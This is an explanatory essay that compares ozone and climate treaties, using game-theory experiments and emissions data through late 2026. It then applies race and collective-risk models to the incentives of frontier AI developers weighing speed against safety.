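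A similar puzzle remains unsolved for HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The atmosphere contains more of it than countries' reports can explain. At their meeting in November 2026, the parties agreed to encourage members to share their measurements voluntarily. But the Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. One dispute, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026), was whether the Secretariat should report on sales through online markets.

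### The Kigali Amendment

HFCs replaced CFCs and HCFCs in most cooling equipment. They don't destroy ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 their use was growing by 10% to 15% a year. That year, the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to phase down HFCs, using an ozone treaty to address a climate problem. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) sets out the schedule.

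| Countries | Limits begin | Final cut from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

The Secretariat expected that without the amendment, yearly HFC emissions would rise from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. The cuts required by the amendment should avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, and nearly all parties have met their first targets. Those targets were easy for developing countries, however, because their first step was a freeze at a level that left room for growth.

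allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment by mid-November 2026. The amendment's ban on trading HFCs with countries that haven't ratified it doesn't start until 2033. Some governments may have joined early to avoid the ban, but most evidently didn't need an immediate penalty. In the United States, companies that made the next generation of refrigerants lobbied for ratification, and the Senate approved it in 2022 with votes from Democrats and Republicans. Industry had behaved in much the same way in the 1980s.

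Funding is a more serious worry. An expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion from the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, allAfrica reported during the November talks. The parties settled on $695 million, nearly half of it left over from earlier years. The Secretariat calls this adequate, but many delegates said it was less than countries need. If the delegates are right, the later, deeper cuts will be harder to make.

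The Kigali Amendment is only a partial test of the Montreal Protocol's approach. It shows that the approach can work for gases that mainly harm the climate, but substitutes already existed for many uses of HFCs, and the protocol's fund and reporting system were already in place.

### What explains the success

Low costs probably mattered most, because they gave the largest users a reason to act whatever others did. But they can't be the whole explanation, because European governments also stood to gain from protecting their citizens, yet several resisted deep cuts while their chemical companies opposed them. Those governments agreed more readily once the companies could sell substitutes too.

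Scientific agreement does more to explain why governments later tightened the Montreal Protocol than why they signed it. When they signed in September 1987, scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the ozone hole, and negotiators had largely left the hole out of their discussions. Scientists proved the link over the next six months, and in 1990 the parties replaced their agreement to halve CFCs with a ban.

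The contribution of the treaty's design is harder to judge. The fund and the trade restrictions were introduced within a few years of each other, as most developing countries were joining, so their effects are difficult to separate. China and India refused to join without financial help, which is good evidence that the fund mattered. The trade restrictions may have mattered more for exporters such as South Korea, which joined in 1992. Neither measure had to offset a large incentive to stay out of the treaty.

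The first cuts were easier to negotiate and check because there were few producers. That advantage can disappear, as it did with CFC-11, because a ban gives small illegal producers a reason to enter the market whenever the banned chemical is cheaper than its substitutes.

Some of these advantages would remain if the cuts were more expensive. Parties could still set modest limits first and tighten them by majority vote, give poorer countries more time, and wait for most large users to join before anyone has to act. These measures cost little, though governments might not accept majority votes that could each commit them to large expenses. The fund would have to grow with the cost of the cuts, and trade penalties would have to exceed what a country saved by staying out. Members might then be unwilling to pay for the fund or impose the penalties.

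More producers would mainly make verification harder. Measuring the air can reveal cheating even when thousands of factories could be responsible, but only if the banned activity releases something instruments can detect and trace.

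## Why countries have cut emissions too slowly

Governments have been negotiating over the climate for about 35 years, and in that time humanity has doubled the total amount of carbon dioxide it has added to the atmosphere (Maslin, Lang and Harvey, 2023, *A short history of the successes and failures*). Cutting emissions is harder than replacing CFCs because whole economies run on fossil fuels, but countries have also done far less than they agree is necessary. One explanation is free riding. Another is that, whatever other countries do, governments give way to domestic industries and voters who would lose from climate policy.

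### Binding targets, then voluntary pledges

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. It set no targets for developing countries. The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers nearly every country but lets each one choose its own target.

| | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who has a target | Industrialised countries that ratified it | Every member |
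| Who sets the target | All members, by negotiation | Each government for itself |
| What happens if a country misses it | It must make up the shortfall later, plus 30% | Experts and other governments review its progress |
| How targets change | Members negotiate a new period | Each country makes a new pledge every five years |

The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. The Senate had voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against joining any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries, and President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. Canada ratified the protocol, but its emissions rose well above its target, and in 2011 it announced that it was leaving.

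The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for missing an emissions target was weak because countries could postpone it indefinitely or withdraw from the treaty (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025, *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*). A country could also refuse a target for the next period, as Japan and Russia did. The remaining countries agreed to cut emissions to 18% below 1990 levels over the years 2013 to 2020, but their targets took legal effect only on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

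### What Kyoto achieved

Every country that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met its first target, though nine did so only by buying permits or credits from abroad. This is weak evidence that the treaty worked, because emissions in Russia and Ukraine had collapsed along with Soviet industry, and both countries could meet their targets without doing anything.

To measure the treaty's effect, researchers have to estimate what emissions would have been without it. One way is the synthetic control method. For each country with a target, researchers find a weighted mix of places without targets whose combined emissions followed a similar path before the treaty. If the country's emissions later fall below the mix's, the gap is an estimate of the treaty's effect.

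Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, applied a version of this method to the industrialised countries and found that the protocol cut emissions in countries that ratified it by about 7%, according to Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*. But Almer and Winkler, in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, found very little evidence of an effect on carbon dioxide in the major emitters with targets. The two results may be closer than they seem, because a recession can easily hide an effect of a few percent in a single country. The countries with targets produced about a quarter of the world's carbon dioxide, so even a 7% cut would have lowered the global total by less than 2%.

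Part of that cut may also have been leakage. Suppose a country closes steel mills that emitted 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and imports the same steel from mills abroad that emit 12 million. Its official emissions fall by 10 million tonnes, but its carbon footprint, which counts the emissions from making what it consumes, rises by 2 million. Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, estimated that a target increased the carbon embodied in a country's imports from countries without targets by about 8%. Felbermayr (2018) concluded that the protocol reduced emissions in countries with targets but did not change their footprints. Estimates of leakage depend heavily on how researchers treat Eastern Europe, where economies were changing quickly for other reasons.

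### Testing pledge and review

The Paris Agreement relies on governments wanting to look good when others review their pledges. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested this approach with 195 students in groups of five, using a variant of their poker-chip game. Each player had five chips worth €0.10 and fifteen worth €1, and every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, every player lost €20. Each chip after the 50th lowered the risk of that loss by two percentage points, so a group that contributed all 100 chips was safe. After the 50th chip, contributing a €1 chip brought an expected return of €0.45 to the player who gave it and €2.25 to the group as a whole.

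Players proposed a group target, then pledged individual contributions, then contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions, they also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient) before contributing, between the two stages or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's money.

Barrett (2015) reported that groups without grading set an average target of 84 chips, pledged about 75 and gave 58. Players proposed targets about 13 chips higher when grading came either before or after the contributions. Grading had less effect on what they gave. Grading at the end raised contributions the most, by 19%, and lowered the average risk of loss from 84% to 62%, but with about ten groups in each version, this could be due to chance. The other two kinds of grading made no clear difference.

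A few free riders greatly reduced their groups' contributions. Of the eleven groups that gave at least 75 chips, only one had a member who gave five or fewer in the first stage. The six groups that gave 50 or fewer averaged between one and two such members. When these players held back, others reduced their own contributions in the second stage, and bad grades did not prevent this.

Del Ponte and colleagues tested whether pledges need penalties to back them up, using a game with 371 people in Singapore, who played in groups of three for up to 18 rounds. Each player chose how many units to produce. Producing more earned a player more money but raised everyone's risk of a disaster that would wipe out their earnings for the round. Selfish players would each produce 25.8 units, with a 60% risk of disaster. The group would earn the most if each player produced 19.2 units, with a 33% risk.

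In some versions, players pledged to stay below a limit of their choice, voted on the whole set of pledges, and then decided whether to join the agreement. The next table compares some of these versions. A pledge counts as ambitious if it was below what the player produced in the first three rounds, before any agreement.

| Version | Average production | Players who joined | Ambitious pledges | Pledges kept |
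|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledges | 23.5 | – | – | – |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 85% | 33% | 90% |
| Pledges with fines for breaking them | 24.0 | 80% | 19% | 98% |
| Pledges with fines and ratings by other players | 23.6 | 67% | 13% | 96% |

Fines made players keep their promises more often but did not reduce production, because players could avoid fines by promising little or staying out. Fewer players joined and promises were less ambitious when there were fines, though both declines could be due to chance. Still, nothing in the results suggests that adding fines to the Paris Agreement would help while governments set their own targets.

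### Emissions and pledges in late 2026

The world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). UNEP now considers warming above 1.5°C unavoidable. Limiting the peak to 1.7°C or 1.8°C and returning to 1.5°C by 2100 would require cutting emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035. About two-thirds of countries have submitted new pledges, which would cut emissions by 11% to 15% over that period if governments fully carried them out.

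Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. It is too early to say that emissions have peaked, because the projection ranges from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6% (Enerdata, *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions*, 2026), and part of the decline comes from an oil shock caused by the conflict in Iran.

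UNEP and the research group Climate Action Tracker project similar warming by 2100 from these trends. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports UNEP's projections, and Climate Action Tracker's are in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026).

| What governments do | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
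| Meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their binding long-term targets | – | 2.1°C |
| Meet every target they have announced | – | 1.9°C |

Governments are not on course to keep all their pledges for the next decade, but even if they did, warming would be only 0.1°C or 0.2°C lower. Most of the shortfall comes from pledges that are too weak, much as in the Singapore experiment.

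The outlook improved for a time. When countries adopted the Paris Agreement, Climate Action Tracker projected about 3.6°C of warming under the policies then in place. It finds that progress has stalled for the past five years, as advances and setbacks have cancelled out. Delay is harmful even without a sharp threshold. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports that every five years of emissions at the current level add about 0.1°C to peak warming.

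### The Antalya conference and the US withdrawal

The UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 (COP31) ended without the political agreement that was supposed to be its main result, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), who write for an advocacy network, blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. They say the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels, and that many developing countries would have accepted a text without that mention.

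Delegates at COP31 did not agree on a programme for deeper emissions cuts or on what countries' pledges should contain. They did agree on 36 other items, including climate finance and adaptation, according to the conference presidency in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. The talks require consensus, whereas members of the ozone treaty can speed up phase-outs of ozone-depleting chemicals by majority vote. Delegates postponed a discussion of their decision-making process to the next conference.

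The United States first left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, under President Donald Trump, and rejoined three months later under President Joe Biden. It left again in January 2026, during Trump's second term. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that this second withdrawal would add about 0.1°C to projected warming. The Trump administration also announced that the country would leave the 1992 UN climate convention, under which the Paris Agreement was adopted.

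No other country left the Paris Agreement after the United States first withdrew. The agreement might have collapsed if governments were willing to act only while every large emitter did. In 2025, with the second US withdrawal under way, China pledged to cut its emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035, its first target for an absolute reduction, and the EU also set a new target for 2035. But other countries have not made up for the missing American cuts. Climate Action Tracker found that the whole round of pledges for 2035 did not change projected warming.

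### Where emissions have fallen

In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change counted at least 18 countries that had, for more than ten years, reduced both the greenhouse gases they produced and the carbon dioxide footprint of what they consumed. That footprint includes emissions from making imported goods, so these countries did not simply move their emissions abroad.

Emissions from power stations can fall quickly, as they did in Britain. Coal supplied about 40% of the country's electricity in 2012 and about 5% in 2018, and the last coal plant closed in September 2024. Britain introduced its own minimum carbon price in 2013, on top of the European carbon price. It also paid for wind farms and applied pollution rules that forced old coal plants to close. Gas replaced some of the coal, so emissions fell less than coal use did.

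The climate policies that work best often seem to be combinations. In 2024, Annika Stechemesser and colleagues looked for large, sudden drops in emissions across 41 countries and compared them with about 1,500 climate policies from 1998 to 2022. Most of the 63 successful cases they found involved more than one policy. Subsidies and regulations often did better alongside a carbon price or tax than alone. Their method would miss a policy that worked gradually, so the other policies weren't necessarily failures.

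Carbon pricing can cut emissions even when the price is low. The EU's carbon market limits the number of permits, and for years permits were so cheap that critics thought the market was useless. In *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, Bayer and Aklin (2020) estimated that it still saved about 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8% of emissions. That was almost half of what EU governments had promised to cut under the Kyoto Protocol. Bayer and Aklin point out that permits can be cheap because firms are polluting less and need fewer of them.

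Emissions can also fall for reasons that have little to do with the climate. The United States never had a binding target, but its carbon dioxide emissions from energy fell by about a fifth between 2005 and 2023, largely because cheap natural gas replaced coal.

### How cheaper clean energy changes the incentives

In the treaty model, a country cuts emissions without an agreement once the cost is lower than its own share of the benefit. The price of electricity from large new solar farms fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023, and in many places these farms are now the cheapest new source of power. Even a government that doesn't care about the climate has a reason to build them, so it has no incentive to free ride on that choice.

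The earlier subsidies are harder to explain as self-interest. Germany began paying generously for solar power in 2000, when it was very expensive, and China later supported the factories that made most of the panels. The price of panels has fallen by roughly 20% each time the world's total installed capacity doubled, so the subsidies made solar power cheaper for everybody. They also brought domestic benefits, such as jobs, exports and cleaner air.

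*Catalytic cooperation* (Hale, 2018) challenges the usual free-rider model. When climate policy also produces private benefits, some countries will want to move first, and when early action lowers costs, others have more reason to follow. One country's effort can then bring others closer to acting, rather than giving them a reason to relax as in the usual model. In this model, a treaty is most useful when it helps the first movers get started. Voluntary pledges that grow over time are better suited to this than to solving a prisoner's dilemma.

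Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts made around the time of the Paris Agreement, according to UNEP. Yet the Global Carbon Project finds that they and electric vehicles meet only two-thirds of the growth in energy demand, which is not enough for a lasting fall in emissions. Cheap solar panels don't give anyone a reason to close a working coal plant early, and they do little to cut emissions from cement or long flights. Countries that switch to clean energy also buy less fossil fuel, which lowers its price and encourages others to burn more. Countries still have largely the same incentive to leave the cost of cutting these remaining emissions to others.

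### Free riding or conflict at home

Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that researchers had put too much weight on free riding. In their view, climate policy depends mainly on a struggle within each country between those who would gain from it and those who would lose. They reasoned that if the free-riding theory were right, governments would match their policies to what other countries do, and would do little until a treaty restrained free riders. They found weak support for both predictions in policy data, archives and interviews with officials.

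Cases that fit their argument are easy to find. Finland, Norway, Sweden and Denmark all introduced carbon taxes between 1990 and 1992, before any treaty required them to cut emissions. The EU started its carbon market in 2005, four years after the United States had rejected Kyoto. Australia and France reversed course after changes in domestic politics. Australia put a price on carbon in 2012 and abolished it in 2014, after an election brought the policy's opponents to power. France dropped a planned rise in fuel tax in 2018 after weeks of protests by drivers.

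Olson's theory helps explain why those who would lose from climate policy often defeat it. A coal company and its workers have a lot to lose from a carbon price and are few enough to organise against it, while the people who would benefit are numerous, scattered and in many cases not yet born. Domestic conflict over climate policy is therefore partly a collective action problem too, among citizens instead of states.

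Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) replied in *Comment* that standard models of collective action imply neither claim, so evidence against the claims is not evidence against the models. In the earlier example of ten countries, a selfish country cuts one unit whatever the others do. It acts without a treaty and does not reciprocate, but it still free rides by cutting less than the ten units that would be best for the group.

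In the standard model, if the first emissions cuts are the most valuable, a country does slightly less when others do more. Governments match one another's efforts only in other versions of the theory, for example when they meet repeatedly and threaten to punish cheaters. The standard model is therefore consistent with other countries staying in the Paris Agreement after the United States left.

The reply is right about the models, but it makes the free-riding explanation harder to test. If that explanation doesn't require countries to reciprocate or wait for a treaty, its main remaining prediction is that they will do too little, which strong domestic opposition would also cause. Aklin and Mildenberger had already observed that many of the facts fit both explanations.

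The International Monetary Fund estimated that governments spent about $1.3 trillion on fossil fuel subsidies in 2022. Free riding can't explain this spending, because a government that weighed only its own country's costs and benefits would charge polluters too little but would not pay people to burn fossil fuels. The influence of fuel users and producers can explain it.

But domestic politics can't be the whole problem. As Nordhaus's figures showed, governments that served their own citizens perfectly would still set carbon prices far below the best level for the world. Free riding should also be strongest for measures that benefit only the climate, and countries do very little of these. For example, removing carbon dioxide directly from the air doesn't make power cheaper or reduce local pollution, and the amount removed this way is tiny compared with the 38 billion tonnes that fossil fuels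 add each year. Free riding probably explains why even well-run governments do too little, while domestic conflict better explains why some countries do much more than others and why policies are adopted and then dropped.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. In *Cooperation and discord in global climate policy*, Keohane and Victor (2016) treat climate change as a collective action problem that no small group of countries can solve, since China and the United States together produced only about a third of emissions. They conclude that the world needs much deeper cooperation than it has achieved. *Global climate policy beyond the Paris Agreement* criticises the UN process for paying too little attention to opponents who obstruct climate policy. If these opponents are the main obstacle, helping people in coal regions find other work may achieve more than another round of talks.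 Some measures, such as the EU's border levy, both encourage cooperation and reduce opposition.

### Whether voters wait for other countries

Free riding could still influence policy if voters refused to pay for emission cuts while other countries did nothing. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries and found little support for making cuts in fossil fuel use depend on whether other countries did the same. People were more willing to punish polluting countries by other means, such as economic sanctions, especially if those countries were breaking a treaty. Such penalties are a more promising basis for cooperation than polluting in retaliation, which would harm everyone.

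Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve found in 2013, from surveys in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, that people preferred climate agreements that more countries joined. This seems to contradict the other surveys, but someone can prefer a broad agreement because it would do more good and still want their own country to act if the agreement fails.

Some governments make part of their climate pledges conditional on what other countries do, hoping to encourage those countries to do more. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger) tested how the public reacts to such pledges with three experiments in ten major emitting countries. Only unconditional pledges made people in other countries more supportive of ambitious policy. A government that wants to influence foreign voters may therefore do better with an unconditional pledge than a conditional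 one.

These answers contrast with behaviour in the laboratory, where many players gave less after others held back. Survey respondents don't have to pay for the policies they support, so they may overstate how long they would keep paying if other countries stopped.

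## How far AI development fits the same dilemma

Researchers worry that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, or that someone could use such systems to make weapons of mass destruction. Safety from these dangers is a public good, because a careful company or country would suffer along with the careless ones. AI development therefore resembles a collective-risk dilemma, except that it also offers a large private reward for getting ahead.

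### The parts of the game

The main players are frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability) and the governments that can regulate or support them. A developer can contribute by doing more safety research, by waiting for test results before it trains or releases a model, or by not building a dangerous system at all. Each of these requires the developer to give something up. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that safety research, capability research and paying customers all compete for the same chips. The shared loss is a catastrophe that would destroy what every developer has built, and possibly far more.

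*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) applies to AI the game that researchers had used for climate change. In this version, contributing means giving something up to follow a safety agreement. The structure fits AI reasonably well, but nobody knows how likely a disaster is, how large the loss would be or how many developers would have to take part.

### How AI differs from climate change

| | Climate change | AI development |
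|---|---|---|
| Main players | Nearly 200 governments, a few of them very large | A small number of companies and states |
| What a holdout gains | Saves the cost of cutting emissions | Saves the cost of safety, and may take the lead |
| How efforts combine | They add up | The least careful developer, or the leading one, may decide the outcome |
| What outsiders can see | Fuel use and gases in the air | Released models, but little of the work inside companies |
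| Evidence of the danger | Measured warming and damage | Some incidents, but mostly forecasts for the worst outcomes |

The small number of players should help, for the reasons Olson gave, but it may not stay small. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all important work as well as people. Few of these could have competed with the largest companies, but if any one developer could set off the danger, the least careful one would matter, whatever its size.

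The biggest difference between climate policy and AI development is probably how much a participant can gain by not cooperating. A country that refuses to cut emissions saves money, but it doesn't usually take over the economies of those that do. A developer that refuses to slow down might take its rivals' customers, and a state that refuses might gain a military advantage. The original game would be closer to AI development if it paid a large bonus to whoever contributed least, provided that the group survived. Cheap solar power has given countries a selfish reason to cut emissions, but much of the profit in AI comes from the activity that creates the danger.

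The threshold is also unknown. Developers don't know which capabilities would be dangerous or how much safety work would be enough. This kind of uncertainty sharply reduced contributions in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments.

Players in those experiments agreed that there was a danger. If half the players in the original game had believed the risk wasn't real and given nothing, the rest would have had no selfish reason to save the group. AI developers and governments disagree about the danger at least this much, and one of them can refuse to contribute without meaning to exploit the others.

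### How much trust slowing down requires

In this example with made-up numbers, each of *n* developers decides whether to slow down, which lowers its payoff by 1. If all slow down, each gets a benefit of 2. If even one doesn't, the danger is as great as before and the others have slowed down for nothing.

Suppose each rival slows down with probability *q*, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them do is *q*^(*n*−1), so slowing down pays when

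2*q*^(*n*−1) > 1, or *q*^(*n*−1) > 0.5.

With two developers, each will slow down only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. With ten, each must be more than 93% confident that any given rival will slow down. This is a coordination game, because each developer would want to slow down if it were sure the others would.

Now add a private gain, *g*, for a developer that races while all the others slow down. Slowing down then pays only when

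2*q*^(*n*−1) − 1 > *gq*^(*n*−1), or *q*^(*n*−1) > 1/(2 − *g*).

| Number of developers | Confidence needed in each rival, no private gain | Private gain of 0.5 | Private gain above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | No level is enough |
| 5 | 84% | 90% | No level is enough |
| 10 | 93% | 96% | No level is enough |

If everyone slows down, each developer ends up 1 better off. Once racing alone is worth more than that, a developer should race even if it is certain the others will slow down. It should also race if it expects any of them to race, since slowing down would then achieve nothing. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise by the others to slow down no longer gives a developer a reason to do the same.

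The greater the danger, the less confident developers need to be that their rivals will slow down. If the benefit were ten times the cost and there were no private gain, each of five developers would need to be only 56% confident in each rival, not 84%. A developer that thought the benefit was smaller than the cost would never slow down, however much it trusted the others.

Assuming that rivals decide independently may make cooperation look harder than it is. If four rivals are subject to the same law, they are likely to comply or break it together, and 60% confidence that the law will work could be enough where there is no private gain. The assumption that the benefit is all-or-nothing is also extreme. If slowing down helped even when some rivals raced, a developer would have some reason to slow down alone, but it would also have more reason to rely on others to do so.

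Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found a similar dividing line for two countries. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If both work at a normal pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a cost *c* from the added danger. Accelerating alone is worthwhile when

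(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

For example, suppose that being first is worth 100, being second is worth 40, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%. The extra chance is worth 30% of 60, or 18. If the added danger lowers each country's payoff by 10, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it lowers each payoff by 30, they are in a coordination game, but both could still end up accelerating, because once one country has accelerated, the other loses the 30 anyway and may as well improve its chance of being first.

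Abraham and colleagues also modelled a longer race in which AGI might arrive in any round. Each country can threaten to accelerate forever if the other accelerates once. This threat works well if AGI is probably far off and the countries earn more in the meantime when neither accelerates. It is weaker when AGI seems close, because a country that wins in the next round cannot be punished afterwards. Countries will deal with each other over the climate for decades, so they have more time to reward and punish each other.

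### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

Developers can also choose how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this choice in a race with *n* teams:

1. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, builds the first powerful AI.
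4. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, it has made its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when

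*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

Teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause the disaster. But cutting safety still improves its chance of winning by just as much, so each team takes more risk.

If everyone's capability is public, the danger depends on the gap between the two strongest teams. The second team can overtake the leader only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by more than that gap. The leader therefore picks the highest safety level at which overtaking isn't worth the risk to the second team. This level is the gap divided by *e*, the hostility between teams, which is 1 at its maximum. With maximum hostility and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

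In the third case, each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams take the most risk, because they have little chance of winning otherwise.

The next table applies the formulas to a race where *µ* is 2, so differences in capability can be twice as large as differences in safety.

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
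| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More hostility never lowers the chance of disaster. More teams usually raise it, but they can lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. For example, if *µ* is 5 and *e* is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

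The finding that teams are safest when they know nothing, which seems to favor keeping progress secret, depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) showed this in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* by letting luck affect the outcome, so that a small lead gives only a slightly better chance of winning. Public information about capabilities was then safer than private information, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. The exception was when small leads were very likely to decide the race, since teams that discover they are close cut safety to win.

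The model also lets each team decide only once, so a team can't see a rival cutting corners and respond, or build trust by being careful for a year. This makes the model's conclusion about secrecy less plausible than its conclusions about hostility and the number of teams, because monitoring is most useful when people can act on what they learn.

### Han's race among imitators

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that earn more. A race lasts many rounds, and in each one a team either follows safety procedures or skips them to save money and move faster. Some teams always follow the procedures, some never do, and others follow them in the first round and then copy their opponent's last move.

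Suppose that cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast, and that the final prize is worth far more than any profits along the way. Two safe teams share the prize equally. Two unsafe teams also share it, but they get it 1.5 times as quickly, and each keeps its gains only if it avoids a disaster. If the risk of disaster is *p*, they do better as a group by being safe when

1.5(1 − *p*) < 1, which means that *p* is above 33%.

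But an unsafe team that races against a safe one takes the whole prize. Safe behaviour therefore spreads through the population only when the risk is above 78%. With five teams, the risk has to be above 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team that wins.

| Risk of disaster from cutting corners | Better for the group | What two teams tend to do | What five teams tend to do |
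|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Cutting corners | Cut corners | Cut corners |
| 33% to 78% | Safety | Cut corners | Cut corners |
| 78% to 94% | Safety | Follow procedures | Cut corners |
| Above 94% | Safety | Follow procedures | Follow procedures |

In Armstrong's model all the teams risk a shared disaster, but in the main version of Han's model only the team that cuts corners suffers. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which that team's rivals suffer too, and found almost the same result for short races, because a safe team that has lost the race has little left to lose. The model leaves out the lives and savings that people in a real losing company would still have, so it probably understates their reasons to want restraint.

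When the prize is far off, profits from each round matter more and safe teams usually do well. In some of these cases, teams are more cautious than is best for the group, so encouraging them to take risks would make them better off. Rules that help in one race can therefore do harm in another. Han's group later compared penalties, according to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022). Punishing all unsafe behaviour discouraged useful innovation where the risk was low. Punishing only teams that had voluntarily promised to be safe avoided this problem and still greatly reduced unsafe behaviour where it was harmful.

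### Why more competitors can mean more danger

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reports a similar result. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger part of its share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. The University of Chicago announced the result in 2026 in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

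If there are enough firms, they race to build AGI even though each expects to end up worse off. Suppose AGI would do 5 units of expected harm to every firm, whoever built it, and the winner would also get a prize of 3. A firm with no rivals would lose 2 by building it, so it wouldn't. But a firm whose rivals are going ahead will suffer the harm anyway, and racing gives it a chance at the prize. This could explain why the head of a company might sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions on the technology.

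Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources always make AGI arrive sooner, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. They therefore don't conclude that governments should simply limit every company's resources. A firm may also gain by committing to a slower, safer approach if this persuades its rivals to slow down.

These results come from a theoretical model, not from data on AI companies. They agree with Armstrong's and Han's results, but all three models assume that safety slows a developer down, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

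Gan tried to separate two reasons developers race. Each developer bears only part of the danger its speed adds, which is the usual free-rider problem, and each also wants to arrive first. In one scenario, three competing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The best common rule would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

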